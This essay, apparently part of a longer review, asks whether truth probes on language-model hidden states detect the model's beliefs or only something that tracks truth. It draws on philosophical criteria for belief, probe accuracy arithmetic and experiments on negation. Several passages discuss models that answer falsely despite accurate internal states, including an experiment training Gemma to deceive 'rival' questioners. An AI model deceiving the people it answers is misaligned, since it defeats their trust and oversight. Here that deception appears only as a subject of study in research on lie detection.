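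Herrmann and Levinstein cite the principle in support of accuracy and use it to limit which questions count. The interpreter starts by assuming that the speaker is right about obvious matters, such as whether there are chairs in the room or whether it is raining, but not about monetary policy or quantum computing. The speaker can therefore turn out to have many false beliefs. A text-only model does not share its interpreter's surroundings, so the obvious questions have to be ones that its training text should have settled and that the researchers can also answer.

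David Lewis, another American philosopher, held a different version of the principle. In the passage Herrmann and Levinstein quote, he says interpreters should attribute even the errors they would have made themselves with the same evidence and training. This comes close to requiring that beliefs be reasonable rather than true. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that reasonableness may be the more appealing requirement in philosophy, because the people who train a model control its evidence. Those people could feed it falsehoods, like the demon Descartes imagined deceiving him about everything, and its beliefs would be very inaccurate even if it reasoned well.

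Herrmann and Levinstein prefer accuracy to reasonableness on practical grounds. Truth is much easier to check, since it is hard to say which falsehoods a model should reasonably believe after reading most of the good text on the internet. They also think that true beliefs lead to success in a way that merely reasonable ones do not. They make an exception for models trained on curated or synthetic text, where reasonableness might be the better test.

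Suppose a developer trains a model on an invented encyclopedia that moves every capital city to a neighbouring country, and the model answers consistently and plans journeys accordingly. Most people would say that it had false beliefs about capitals, if it had beliefs at all. The accuracy criterion allows this verdict as long as the model is right about other things, because the test excludes questions about capitals, on which nobody would expect such a model to have true beliefs. But if the encyclopedia were false throughout, no suitable questions would remain, and we could not use the criterion to distinguish a thoroughly deceived believer from a system with no beliefs.

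Accuracy is also hard to use as a test for ordinary models, because researchers can measure it only on settled facts. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore exclude much of philosophy and economics, predictions, and any science still under debate. This leaves out questions on which we would like to know what a model believes, such as whether humans have free will, whether most people benefit from multivitamins, and whether string theory is right. On the facts that remain, truth coincides with other properties, such as being easy to verify online or being true and believed by most Westerners, and a probe can score well by tracking one of these instead. High scores can easily mislead. Azaria and Mitchell's truth classifier, for example, did well until someone tested it on sentences containing "not".

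Like the usual method for truth probes, the criterion leaves out nearly all diagnostic items. Herrmann and Levinstein mention that researchers might sometimes use questions on which they suspect a model has false beliefs, but expect this to be unusual for highly capable models. They describe true beliefs as a starting point. Once a method reliably identifies those, they say, researchers can extend it to systematically false beliefs and so find subjects on which a model keeps making mistakes.

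This extension would work only if the method found the model's own tag at the start, because a probe that followed some correlate of the correct labels instead would miss the false beliefs. The uniformity criterion is supposed to justify the step from familiar subjects to new ones, but Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge some weak evidence against uniformity. Marks and Tegmark found that truth sometimes lay along different directions even for plain and negated statements about the same cities.

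### Can a tag for truth be wrong?

Herrmann and Levinstein say that Harding's information criterion corresponds to their accuracy criterion, and that her use criterion is similar to theirs. They call her misrepresentation criterion redundant for their purposes, because a model with a representation of truth could misrepresent any claim by giving it the wrong truth value.

They add that testing for use already involves switching truth values. In their example, a model recommends an umbrella to someone going out in the rain who could also take a newspaper or an apple. A researcher then shifts the hidden state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity. If the model now recommends the newspaper, because it would at least give some protection, this is evidence that it was using the tag.

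If the tag does stand for truth, they are right and a separate criterion adds nothing, because for any sentence one setting of the tag would be right and the other wrong. But a tag can have two settings without standing for truth, just as a light switch has two settings, neither of which is a mistake.

Suppose that a model's tag is on for the sentence "Bats are blind", which is false but widely believed. The tag is wrong if it stands for *true* but right if it stands for *commonly accepted*. Both readings fit the easy statements in the usual test sets, and both may also fit the result of switching the tag off. If the model then stops claiming that bats are blind, we would expect that whether it had been trying to state the truth or to repeat common opinion.

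Coherence does not remove the difficulty. Herrmann and Levinstein themselves list "believed by most Westerners" and truth at some other possible world among the properties that would pass a test of coherence. A tag for truth at another world could follow the laws of logic perfectly, but it could be wrong only about that world. So a tag can carry truth values without being able to be wrong about ours.

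Further tests of use might help. A researcher could ask the model whether bats are blind and, separately, whether most people think so. If the tag is on but the model answers that bats can see and that many people think they are blind, the tag is apparently not the model's own judgment about whether bats are blind. Herrmann and Levinstein could therefore say that a fully developed use criterion would serve the same purpose as Harding's third criterion. That may well be right, but they also say that no comprehensive tests for use exist yet, because nobody understands the overall procedure by which a model produces its output.

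Harding's criterion doesn't settle what the tag stands for either, since she chooses the property in advance. The tag on "Bats are blind" would be a misrepresentation if she chose truth, but correct if she chose common acceptance. Stating the criterion separately is useful in practice because the investigator then has to describe a case in which the state would be wrong, and those are the cases on which rival readings disagree.

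### Accurate maps and lost drivers

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, agrees with much of Harding's account but leaves out misrepresentation. He discusses representation in general and takes no position on whether models have beliefs. He proposes that an internal state represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in that behaviour. Behaviour is *robust* if small changes in circumstances would not disrupt it. He offers the four conditions as sufficient but does not claim that they are necessary.

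His main example is a street map of Toronto. The map carries information about the streets, and a driver can exploit that information by using it to decide where to turn. If she could use the map only to soak up spilled milk, she would not be exploiting the information.

Shea and Harding hold that correct representation explains success and misrepresentation explains failure. Yetman objects that the same map can lead to either. A driver who lines it up with her compass will reliably find her way, and one who lines it up the opposite way will reliably get lost, but it would be strange to say that only the first has a map. A driver who kept to the highways would also do as well with a map that was right only about the highways as with a perfect one. Success and failure depend on both the map and how the driver uses it, so Yetman concludes that misrepresentation does not belong among the criteria.

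His point about explanation is a good one, and it applies directly to language models. A model trained to mislead people might have accurate hidden states and give false answers on purpose. Herrmann and Levinstein allow for this, noting that a deceiver, like a truth-teller, does better with more true beliefs. So true beliefs help explain a model's success only together with some idea of what it is trying to do, which nobody can infer from its accuracy.

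It is less clear that the examples show Harding's criterion to be too strong, because they include no representation that it excludes. Harding requires only that misrepresentation be possible. Both maps could show a street in the wrong place, and the highway map shows most streets in the wrong place. She also already accepts that misrepresentation does not always make performance worse. The examples weaken one of her reasons for the criterion but do not refute the criterion itself.

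In a footnote, Yetman offers what would be a real counterexample to Harding's criterion. Knowledge is a representational state, but because it is factive it cannot misrepresent, so the criterion would apparently imply that knowledge does not represent anything. One natural reply is that when Ana knows that it is raining, she is in a state she might also have been in if the rain had just stopped. The state would then have been a false belief, not knowledge. On this reply, the state itself can be false even though the word "knowledge" applies only when it is true. Some philosophers deny that knowing contains a separate state of this kind, and for them the footnote is a stronger objection.

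Yetman also objects that Harding ties representation to a single task. A map of Toronto should help explain how someone gets between any two places in the city, not just from Union Station to the Eaton Centre. This breadth of use seems even more important for belief. Someone who believes that it is raining will take an umbrella, cancel a picnic and bring in the washing. A tag that affected only a model's answers to true-or-false questions would be a poor candidate for a belief, however accurate it was.

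Leaving out misrepresentation creates a problem, though. On Yetman's conditions, the magnet in Dretske's bacterium can perhaps represent both the magnetic field and the direction of low oxygen, in which case there is no single answer to whether it is wrong near a bar magnet. Yetman might reply that the oxygen-related behaviour isn't robust, since a bar magnet can disrupt it. But a theory of false belief must still provide an answer, and his conditions were not designed to do that. He says that accuracy, coherence and uniformity may be plausible constraints on belief, though not on representation in general.

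### Having a standard and meeting it

All three proposals concern what a state does or how often it is right. Hofweber and colleagues focus instead on the standard by which a state counts as right, which for beliefs is truth. Whiting, in *Should I believe the truth*, says that to call something correct is to judge that it meets a certain standard and is free from error. Fassio (2011), in *Belief, Correctness and Normativity*, describes philosophers who conclude that no purely descriptive account of belief can succeed. Others reply that the standard only sorts beliefs into correct and incorrect, and implies nothing about what anyone should do.

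Whichever side is right, a state can be subject to a standard without meeting it. Hofweber and colleagues illustrate the difference with examples about rationality. A person with contradictory beliefs falls short of the norm of consistency, but a toaster does not, because the norm does not apply to it. Similarly, a false belief fails to meet the standard of truth, but that standard does not apply to a pattern in the snow.

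Accuracy is therefore not enough for belief. If a model learned only to predict text, and the text happened to be mostly true, its hidden states might closely match the facts without having truth as their standard. But Hofweber and colleagues think one could argue that truth had become part of the states' purpose if the developers had deliberately selected the text for its truth.

This has an odd consequence. Two developers could train identical models on the same text, one choosing it because it was true and the other because it was free. The models would be the same inside, so no probe could distinguish them, yet only the first model's states could be beliefs. Philosophers who explain content by function accept such consequences, but researchers who hope to find beliefs by examining a model's internal states may find this one hard to accept.

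Fine-tuning may not provide the right standard either, because the people who rate a model's answers can reward only what they believe to be true. Hofweber and colleagues raise this worry but do not resolve it. The problem is the same as with the bats, since the model's states may have acquired the function of matching either the facts or the raters' opinions.

Hofweber and colleagues measure how strongly a model believes a claim without considering whether the claim is true. The researcher asks the model "Is it the case that *p*?", adds up the probabilities of all the ways of saying yes, and divides by the total for yes and no together. If the model gives 0.6 to the various forms of "yes", 0.2 to those of "no" and the remaining 0.2 to evasive replies, its strength of belief is 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75. A model that was wrong about everything would still get a score for each claim. Hofweber and colleagues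 warn that the measure would fail for a model that had learned to lie.

### How much accuracy, and on which questions

The four views differ a good deal in what they demand.

| View | Accuracy required | On which questions | Place of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harding | Enough for a probe to succeed on new inputs, with no fixed figure | The inputs of one chosen task | Must be possible |
| Herrmann and Levinstein | Reasonable accuracy, as a matter of degree | Settled facts that training should have taught the model | Follows from having a tag for truth |
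| Yetman | Some information about the feature, however little | Whatever bears on the system's behaviour towards that feature | Not a requirement |
| Hofweber and colleagues | None | None in particular | A false belief is defective but is still a belief |

Harding and Yetman both measure information by *mutual information*. For a label Z and a hidden state *h*, this is

I(Z; *h*) = H(Z) − H(Z | *h*),

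where H(Z) is the uncertainty about the label beforehand and H(Z | *h*) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the hidden state. If half the statements in a set are true, H(Z) is 1 bit. Suppose that a tag is right about 60 per cent of them, and equally often for true and false ones. It carries only about 0.03 bits, which is enough for Yetman's first condition, although he expects the figure to be much higher in most real cases. Harding sets a threshold but doesn't say where. She points out that a probe's average error on new inputs, measured in bits, is at least as large as the uncertainty that remains. A probe with an average error of 0.4 bits therefore shows that the hidden states carry at least 0.6.

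A tag that is right 90 per cent of the time carries about 0.53 bits of information. A tag that is right only 10 per cent of the time carries the same amount, because someone who knew that it was usually wrong could reverse it. A probe trained on correct labels learns to do this. If a model's tag were on for most false statements and off for most true ones, the probe would learn to read "on" as false, and its accuracy would be 90 per cent. On true-or-false questions, then, such a probe will not reveal that a tag is usually wrong. To find that out, a researcher would have to see how the rest of the model uses the tag, for instance whether the model asserts the statements for which the tag is on.

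## A probe that is always right: a worked example

A probe trained on correct labels will learn to reverse a tag that is usually wrong. When the tag is nearly always right, training still pushes the probe to match the labels rather than the tag, but this is harder to notice because the two disagree on so few statements.

Suppose that researchers have labelled 1,000 statements "true" or "false", and that a model has a definite belief about each of them. It is mistaken about 20. For instance, it believes that Bissau is in Congo, although it is the capital of Guinea-Bissau. Imagine two probes. The *belief reader* classifies every statement as the model does, so it scores 98 per cent. The *truth detector* classifies every statement correctly, so it scores 100 per cent.

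The belief reader is the better probe for finding out what the model believes, but training on ground-truth labels favours the truth detector. Logistic regression adjusts a probe's weights to reduce the average of a penalty, −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the probe gives to a statement's correct label. If both probes always give 99 per cent probability to the label they choose, the penalty is about 0.01 for a correct classification and 4.6 for an incorrect one. Over the 1,000 statements, the average is about 0.10 for the belief reader and 0.01 for the truth detector. If both probes can be built from the hidden states, training will therefore move towards the truth detector.

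Choosing the most accurate of several finished probes has the same effect, because it would discard the belief reader. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) selected probes this way in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, which came before their four criteria for belief. They rebuilt an earlier truth classifier by training ten probes for each dataset and layer and keeping the most accurate.

### Why the method is circular

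A researcher who took the truth detector's output as a list of the model's beliefs would conclude that the model had no false beliefs. Her reasoning would be circular, because she had already assumed that the model believes what is true when she used correct labels as examples of its beliefs. Her method would also hide the mistake about Bissau, which is the sort of thing she would want to find.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) make a similar point in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* with the sentence "The city of Bissau is in Congo". A map shows that the sentence is false, but not how the model would label it. The model may never have come across Bissau in training, in which case it has no view. They argue that the usual probes therefore capture the researchers' labelling choices and not what the model holds. Their own probe has a third class, "neither", for statements about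 which a model has too little information. The third class helps with missing beliefs but less with false ones, because the probe's statistical guarantee is still about how often its predictions include the ground-truth label.

Researchers can instead avoid statements that the model might get wrong, as Marks and Tegmark tried to do. If they dropped the 20 that the model gets wrong here, the belief reader and the truth detector would both score 980 out of 980. Training would then no longer favour the truth detector, but it would give no reason to prefer the belief reader either.

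*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) calls such complete agreement between two possible labels *perfect aliasing* and studies it in a game. In each round, the prompt told a model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and then either an ally or a rival asked for it. Jayabahu trained Google's Gemma-2-9B with rewards for telling allies the truth and rivals the opposite. The secret and the prescribed answer are opposites in the rival rounds but the same in the ally rounds, so nobody can tell from the ally rounds alone which of the two a probe fitted to them has learned.

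Jayabahu scored probes fitted only to ally rounds as detectors of the secret, and across three training runs their average AUROC on rival rounds was 0.006. They ranked the rounds almost perfectly backwards, as a probe for the prescribed answer would. Probes fitted to both kinds of round had an AUROC of 1, so the secret was still readable. They also had about twice as many examples, so separating the labels may not explain the whole gain. In another test, on Llama-3.1-8B, two probes classified every held-out ally round correctly, but one had an AUROC of 0.08 on the same rival rounds where the other had 0.99. The game is far simpler than ordinary belief. The prompt states the secret, so the probes may just read a copy of it, and Jayabahu makes no claim about what the model believes. Even so, the test shows that two probes with identical perfect records can measure very different things.

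### How accuracy limits agreement

Accuracy does put some limits on how well a probe matches a model's beliefs. Suppose that each item has only two possible answers, that the probe is right on a share *a* of them, and that the model's belief is right on a share *b*. Let *x* be the share on which both are right. Then both are wrong on a share 1 − *a* − *b* + *x*. With only two answers, two wrong verdicts are the same verdict, so the probe and the belief agree on

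*x* + (1 − *a* − *b* + *x*) = 1 − *a* − *b* + 2*x*.

The overlap *x* can't be larger than the smaller of *a* and *b*. It also can't be smaller than *a* + *b* − 1, when that is positive. Putting in these two extremes gives

*a* + *b* − 1 ≤ agreement ≤ 1 − |*a* − *b*|.

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, give limits of this kind for comparing the errors of people and image-recognition programs.

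Suppose the probe is right on 95 out of 100 statements and the model's beliefs are right on 80. If the probe's 5 errors all fall among the beliefs' 20, it misreports 15 beliefs, the minimum possible. If none of them do, it misreports 25, the maximum. A probe that read beliefs perfectly would be exactly as accurate as the beliefs, so a more accurate probe must misreport at least the difference between the two accuracies.

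If *a* = 1, both limits equal *b*. The truth detector therefore matches the model's beliefs on all 980 statements that the model has right and none of the 20 that it has wrong, or 98 per cent of the 1,000. An accurate encyclopedia would match them just as often, without access to the model's hidden states.

Some of this agreement is due to chance. If the 95 per cent probe and the 80 per cent belief made their errors independently, they would agree on 0.95 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 77 per cent of the statements. A measure called *error consistency* corrects for this:

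κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Here κ can be at most (0.85 − 0.77) / 0.23 ≈ 0.35, where 1 would mean identical patterns of error. For a perfect probe, observed and chance agreement are both *b*, so κ is 0. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) points out that this happens however accurate the other classifier is, unless it is also perfect, in which case κ is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero.

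Klein and colleagues advise people who compare image classifiers with humans to use images that the humans get right about half the time. The same advice would suit belief probes, which could be tested on the 20 statements that the model has wrong and 20 that it has right. The belief reader would agree with the model on all 40, and the truth detector would agree with it on only 20. Scored against the ground-truth labels, the belief reader would get 50 per cent, which looks like guessing.

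### What the hidden states leave out

So far we have only supposed that a truth detector exists. A defender of truth probes can reply that, where a model has a fact wrong, no simple probe could detect the truth. As Levinstein and Herrmann point out, a probe's only input is the hidden state. If training left the model with the wrong location for Bissau, its hidden state for the sentence about Congo may be just like its hidden states for true sentences. A simple probe fitted to the other statements would then classify the sentence as true. In that case the probe can at best recover the model's own estimate, and the 20 labels that don't match the model's beliefs add a little noise that the fitting mostly averages out.

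*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) examined false answers that arise from misleading associations a model learned in training. The hidden states for these answers largely overlapped with those for correct answers, and the standard methods for detecting errors did not work on them. This is some evidence that hidden states sometimes don't encode whether an answer is true, but it doesn't show that probes read belief instead. The paper concludes that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something from training, and a person can recall a rumour without believing it. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) does suggest that probes trained on true and false statements may capture a model's internal belief.

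The reply fails if the probe can reach the right answer some other way, such as by memorising facts. A linear probe for Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 weights, and when that exceeds the number of training statements, the probe can usually fit any set of labels, including the 20 that contradict the model. Penalising large weights makes memorisation harder, and testing on new statements will expose much of it, but a probe that learned where Bissau is from one sentence may still apply that fact to a new one.

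The wording of the statements may also reveal which ones are true. If researchers copied the true statements from an encyclopedia and made up the false ones, the false ones might be shorter or vaguer. Hidden states reflect these differences too, so a probe could score well without using the model's judgement of whether a statement is true.

Finally, a probe may draw a conclusion from the hidden state that the model doesn't draw. Levinstein and Herrmann compare this to someone who earns money by predicting share prices and whose only source of information is an uncle who is always wrong. He predicts the opposite of whatever his uncle says. His predictions are not his uncle's opinions, and his uncle still buys shares according to his own opinions. Restricting a probe to the hidden state therefore ensures that it has no other information, but not that it uses this information as the model does.

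Simple probes are less prone to this problem. Suppose the model's hidden state encodes that Bissau is Portuguese-speaking and that Congo isn't, but the model never compares the two. A probe that did compare them might treat the sentence as suspicious even though the model believes it. A small neural network used as a probe can make this comparison, but a linear probe can't make it from those two features alone, because no weighted sum of two yes-or-no features is high exactly when they match. The reply from limited access is therefore fairly convincing for a linear probe tested on unfamiliar topics, and much less convincing for a powerful probe tested on topics like those it was trained on.

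### When a probe outscores the model's answers

Researchers can check how often a model's answers are right, but they cannot directly check its beliefs. What they often find is that a probe is more accurate than the answers. *Cognitive Dissonance* (2023) notes that this has led some researchers to conclude that models "lie", but it treats deception as only one of three kinds of disagreement between probes and outputs. Suppose that a model answers 80 per cent of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly and a probe gets 90 per cent. There are at least four possible explanations, and different observations would favour each:

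1. *The model's beliefs are more accurate than its answers.* It may repeat a popular misconception, or agree with the user, despite having the right answer inside. If so, the probe's verdicts should fit what the model does elsewhere. A model that answers "yes" when someone asks whether Bissau is in Congo might still plan a trip there by way of Guinea-Bissau. Shifting the hidden state along the probe's direction should also change the plan.
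2. *The answer threshold is in the wrong place.* Imagine that the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.8 for every true statement and 0.6 for every false one. If it answers "yes" whenever the probability is above 0.5, it will always answer "yes" and be right half the time. With a cut-off at 0.7, it would always be right. A probe gets its cut-off from labelled examples, so it avoids this problem. This explanation gains support if the gap disappears when researchers fit a cut-off for the model's answers in the same way, or compare AUROCs.
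3. *The questions or answers contain cues.* The evidence for this would be that a classifier with access only to the wording, such as the length of each answer, does about as well as the probe, or that the probe's advantage disappears once researchers balance the wording of true and false items.
4. *The probe learned facts from its labels.* In that case its advantage should shrink on people, places and topics that were absent from its training set. A probe that can also learn randomly shuffled labels has at least the capacity to do this.

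Several of these may be true at once, and experiments on "hidden knowledge" try to separate them. Only the first gives a reason to think the probe has revealed what the model believes. The second is about how the model turns a good internal score into an answer, and the third and fourth are about the test and the probe.

### Always right, but able to be wrong

Now suppose the model is right about all 1,000 statements. The belief reader and the truth detector then give the same output, and both score 100 per cent. As with the child on the island without aeroplanes, a perfect record doesn't show that the state could not have been false.

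A probe that has always been right can become wrong when the world changes. A model's weights normally stay fixed once training ends, so its hidden state for a given sentence stays the same too. Suppose a model's training ended in 2022, before Elizabeth II died on 8 September. Its hidden state for "Elizabeth II is the reigning British monarch" would have been the same on 9 September as on 7 September, and so would any probe's score for that sentence. A probe with a perfect record would have become wrong about the sentence when she died, so its record did not show that it was unable to err.

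The belief reader and the truth detector give different results only on diagnostic items like this one. To use these items, researchers need some reason other than the probe's score to think that the model has a false belief. A single wrong answer isn't enough, since the model may not believe what it writes. Better evidence would be that it gives the same wrong answer however people phrase the question, that it makes plans based on that answer, or that its training text contained only the false version. Some researchers go further and take the probe's training labels from the model itself.

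Even a good diagnostic item rules out only some explanations of what a probe detects. If a probe still scores the sentence about Elizabeth II as true, it isn't detecting what is true now, but it might be detecting what the model believes, what was true in early 2022, or what most texts from before then stated.

### A sentence that no probe can classify correctly

In *Truth is not a direction*, a July 2026 blog post, Abel Jansma argues that no probe can be right about every sentence. He considers the sentence "The truth probe's score for this sentence evaluates to FALSE." If the probe returns TRUE, the sentence is false, and if it returns FALSE, the sentence is true, so the probe is wrong either way. The argument applies to linear probes and to much more complicated ones, as long as English can describe them. It adapts Alfred Tarski's theorem that a sufficiently expressive language can't contain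 an expression that applies to all and only its own true sentences.

Jansma trained a small probe on Qwen3.5-4B using 120 sentences. It classified 94 per cent of 36 new sentences correctly, but its scores for sentences like the one above were erratic. Self-reference alone does not explain this, because the probe scored "This sentence is written in English" accurately. He presents the experiment only as a toy example.

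He also considers letting truth come in degrees between 0 and 1. The classic liar sentence, "This sentence is not true", then has a consistent value of one half, because its value *x* must equal 1 − *x*. But "This sentence has truth score less than 0.5" still has no consistent value. If its score is below 0.5, it is true and should score 1, and if its score is 0.5 or more, it is false and should score 0. A third verdict such as "neither" would not help, because a probe that returned it for Jansma's original sentence would have failed to classify a false sentence as false.

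Jansma's example, which he calls a paradox, leads to a contradiction only if we assume that the probe is always right. Once someone has run a particular probe, the sentence is either true or false, and anyone can tell which by looking at the output. His method finds one mistake in any given probe. It rules out a truth detector for all of English, but not one for our 1,000 statements, none of which mention a probe.

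The argument also doesn't help decide whether a probe reads beliefs, because the same construction works on people. If Ana believes the sentence "Ana does not believe this sentence", she believes something false, and if she doesn't, there is a truth that she fails to believe. A guaranteed error by the probe also doesn't show that any state of the model is false, since the error may be entirely the probe's. Jansma himself thinks that truth probes are useful.

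Real probes seem to have trouble with circular sentences even when logic doesn't require them to fail. *Phantom Paradoxes* (2026) fitted truth directions to 64 true and 64 false arithmetic statements in several models, then applied them to groups of statements whose truth depended on one another in a circle. The AUROC was between 0.44 and 0.51, about what guessing would give, compared with 0.69 to 0.85 for matching groups without the circle. Tarski's theorem can't explain this failure, because the circular items had correct answers.

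## Azaria and Mitchell's truth classifier and the sentences with "not"

The disjunction problem also arises outside philosophers' examples. In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained one of the first truth probes and took it to detect what a language model believed. Within a few months, Levinstein and Herrmann found that the method often did worse than guessing on sentences containing the word "not". Researchers have since tried to find out what such probes detect, if not simply truth.

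### The classifier

Azaria and Mitchell had a reason to expect a text predictor to keep track of truth. The sentence "The sun orbits the Earth" is likely to be followed by a remark that this is an old misconception, while "The Earth orbits the sun" is more likely to be followed by something about the other planets. A model that predicts the next words well should therefore represent the difference somewhere in its hidden states.

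Azaria and Mitchell put together 6,084 sentences on six topics: cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. For the first five topics, they wrote each true sentence from a row of a reference table, such as "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1", and made a false one by taking the value from another row, which gave hydrogen the atomic number 34. For the scientific facts, they asked ChatGPT for well-known facts and then for the opposite of each. Two people checked the results, and Azaria and Mitchell dropped the 48 facts that either person questioned.

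They ran the sentences through two models with 32 layers each, OPT-6.7b and Llama 2 7b, and recorded hidden states from layers 16, 20, 24, 28 and 32. Their classifier was a small neural network with three layers. They trained it on the ground-truth labels for five topics and tested it on the sixth, holding out each topic in turn.

The classifier's average accuracy was highest at layer 20 for OPT (71 per cent) and at layer 16 for Llama 2 (83 per cent). Accuracy varied considerably by topic. With Llama 2, it was about 92 per cent for sentences on cities but only 69 per cent for those on chemical elements. Showing OPT a few labelled examples and then asking it about a new sentence gave an accuracy of about 54 per cent, barely better than chance.

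Azaria and Mitchell thought that testing on an unfamiliar topic forced the classifier to extract "the LLM's internal belief". A classifier that has never seen a sentence about chemical elements can't have learned from its labels which ones are true. But it could have learned to detect some other property that goes along with truth on all six topics, and that property would work just as well on the unfamiliar one.

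Some of Azaria and Mitchell's results do look like what a belief reader would produce. They conjectured that the classifier did better on cities and companies because the models' training text contained more about those topics. They did not check the training text, but if they were right, the classifier's errors partly followed gaps in what the models had learned. The classifier also gave the true sentence "Kevin Durant is a basketeer" a score of only 0.05. "Basketeer" is a rare word for a basketball player that OPT had apparently not learned, so the low score may reflect that gap, though this is only one example.

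Azaria and Mitchell also tested the classifier on 245 statements that OPT had written itself, of which human judges counted 48.6 per cent as true. Its best accuracy was only 64 per cent, because it accepted about 70 per cent of the statements. They suspected that it might be accepting any sentence that seemed plausible. When they used some of the statements to choose a higher cut-off, of about 0.88, accuracy on the rest rose to 71 per cent. This improvement doesn't settle whether the scores measure truth or plausibility.

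### Adding "not"

Anyone who believes that the earth orbits the sun should also believe that the negation of that statement is false. Levinstein and Herrmann therefore treated negation as the simplest test of whether the classifier had found a representation of truth. They rebuilt the classifier for LLaMA 30b, a larger model with 60 layers, and read the hidden states at layers 52, 56 and 60. Then they negated some of the statements about scientific facts and companies, so that "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of the new statements were true.

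They tested the classifier on the negated statements twice. The first time, it had been trained only on plain statements about other topics. The second time, its training data also included the plain versions of the test statements and negated statements from the other of the two topics. The ranges below cover the three layers.

| Topic | Plain statements | Negated statements, trained on plain ones only | Negated statements, trained on some negated ones too |
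|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81–83% | 37–41% | 53–60% |
| Companies | 72–77% | 43–56% | 57–63% |

A classifier that ignored the word "not" would have done even worse, scoring about 18 per cent, because it would have given the wrong verdict on a negated fact whenever it was right about the plain one. The actual classifier was somewhere between ignoring negation and understanding it.

Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the classifier had probably learned some feature that correlated with truth in the training sentences but not in slightly different ones. Their test does not show whether LLaMA 30b's hidden states also contain a better feature that the classifier missed.

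### Other properties that fit the labels

Adding more negated sentences to the training set might cure the trouble with "not". Levinstein and Herrmann thought a more general problem would remain, because many properties besides truth fit the labels on sentences like these. Their examples include:

- true and containing no negation;
- true and easy to verify online;
- true and commonly believed;
- true or asserted in textbooks;
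- true or believed by most Westerners;
- accepted by the scientific community.

"True or believed by most Westerners" has the same form as Fodor's *horse or cow on a dark night*. The table below compares four of the candidates on five sentences. Suppose that most Westerners believe people have exactly five senses (balance is a sixth), and that Caesar did eat an egg on the day in question.

| Sentence | True | True and contains no negation | True or believed by most Westerners | True and easy to verify online | Can researchers label it? |
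|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tripoli is a city in Libya. | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Rome is the name of a country. | no | no | no | no | yes |
| Rome is not the name of a country. | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Humans have exactly five senses. | no | no | yes | no | yes |
| Caesar ate an egg on the day he crossed the Rubicon. | yes | yes | yes | no | no |

The plain sentences about Tripoli and Rome are typical of Azaria and Mitchell's data, and all four properties agree on them. Ten thousand more sentences of this kind would not help distinguish the properties. If two hypotheses give the same probability to every label, new labels leave the odds between them unchanged.

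Negated sentences can test for the property that excludes negation, as they did here. Popular misconceptions can test whether a probe follows common opinion, but only if someone labels them correctly, which isn't always easy. Levinstein and Herrmann noticed that the data set's scientific facts included the statement that humans have five senses, which is not clearly true. If the label on such a sentence follows common opinion, training will favour a probe that does the same.

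No labelled data could separate truth from "true and verifiable", because that would take a sentence that is true but impossible to verify, like the one about Caesar's egg, and nobody can label such a sentence. Levinstein and Herrmann therefore expected better training sets to rule out some of the rivals to truth but never all of them.

The same gap affects disputed questions, such as Levinstein and Herrmann's example of whether raising the minimum wage to 15 dollars an hour would increase unemployment. A probe for truth and a probe for scientific acceptance might give different results on that question, and the sentences about Tripoli provide no reason to trust one probe over the other.

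### Truth and likely text

One important rival to truth is how likely the text is. A text predictor's hidden states must reflect likelihood in some way, and true sentences are often more likely than false ones. Marks and Tegmark found that the truth of their plain statements about cities correlated at 0.85 with the probability that the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 assigned to them. The correlation was 0.95 for their statements about Spanish translations.

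Negation reverses this relationship between truth and likelihood. After "The city of Paris is not in", the model gives "France" a higher probability than any other country, although "France" makes the sentence false. The correlation was −0.63 for the negated city statements and −0.89 for the negated translations. Such statements can therefore help distinguish a probe that detects truth from one that detects likelihood. The probes that Marks and Tegmark trained to detect likely wording did worse than chance on these sets because the likelier statements tended to be false. They trained those probes on text unrelated to facts, with each piece ending in either the most likely next token or the 100th most likely.

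Their interventions on false translations are harder to interpret. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the difference-of-means direction moved the output 77 per cent of the way to the output for true translations when it was trained on plain city statements, and 85 per cent when it was trained on negated ones as well. But the direction from likely and unlikely text also moved the output 70 per cent of the way, though it is a poor guide to truth. In the 70-billion-parameter model, it moved the output further than the direction from plain city statements did, 68 per cent of the way against 58.

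Marks and Tegmark suggest that this happened because truth and likelihood nearly coincide on plain Spanish translations, the only statements they used for the interventions. If so, their experiment cannot distinguish a direction for truth from one for likelihood. Tests of use, like tests of accuracy, need statements on which truth and likelihood differ. The directions for truth were more effective than the likelihood direction at the opposite task, making true translations look false. The likelihood direction moved the larger model only 27 per cent of the way, while the two city-trained directions moved it about 90 per cent or more.

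They also found that what a direction represents may depend on the model and the layer. In the 13-billion-parameter model, true and false statements of the form "*x* is larger than *y*" separated in the opposite direction to those of the form "*x* is smaller than *y*". In the larger model, they separated in the same direction. Within the 13-billion-parameter model, plain and negated city statements separated in opposite directions in the early layers, at right angles in the middle layers, and in roughly the same direction in later layers. One possible explanation is that the early layers represent something like *close association*, which holds between Beijing and China whether or not the sentence contains "not", and that later layers represent something nearer to truth.

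### Truth and negation

Marks and Tegmark did not establish why probes fitted to plain statements fail on negated ones. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, proposed an explanation that uses two directions instead of one. Let *t* be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let *n* be +1 for a plain statement and −1 for one containing "not". They approximate the hidden state *h* of a statement as

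*h* ≈ *m* + *t* *g* + *t* *n* *q*,

where *m* is the average hidden state for the topic. The direction *g* points from false to true whether or not the statement contains "not". The direction *q* points from false to true for plain statements and from true to false for negated ones.

A linear probe with weights *w* gives such a statement the score

*w* · (*h* − *m*) ≈ *t* (*w* · *g* + *n* *w* · *q*).

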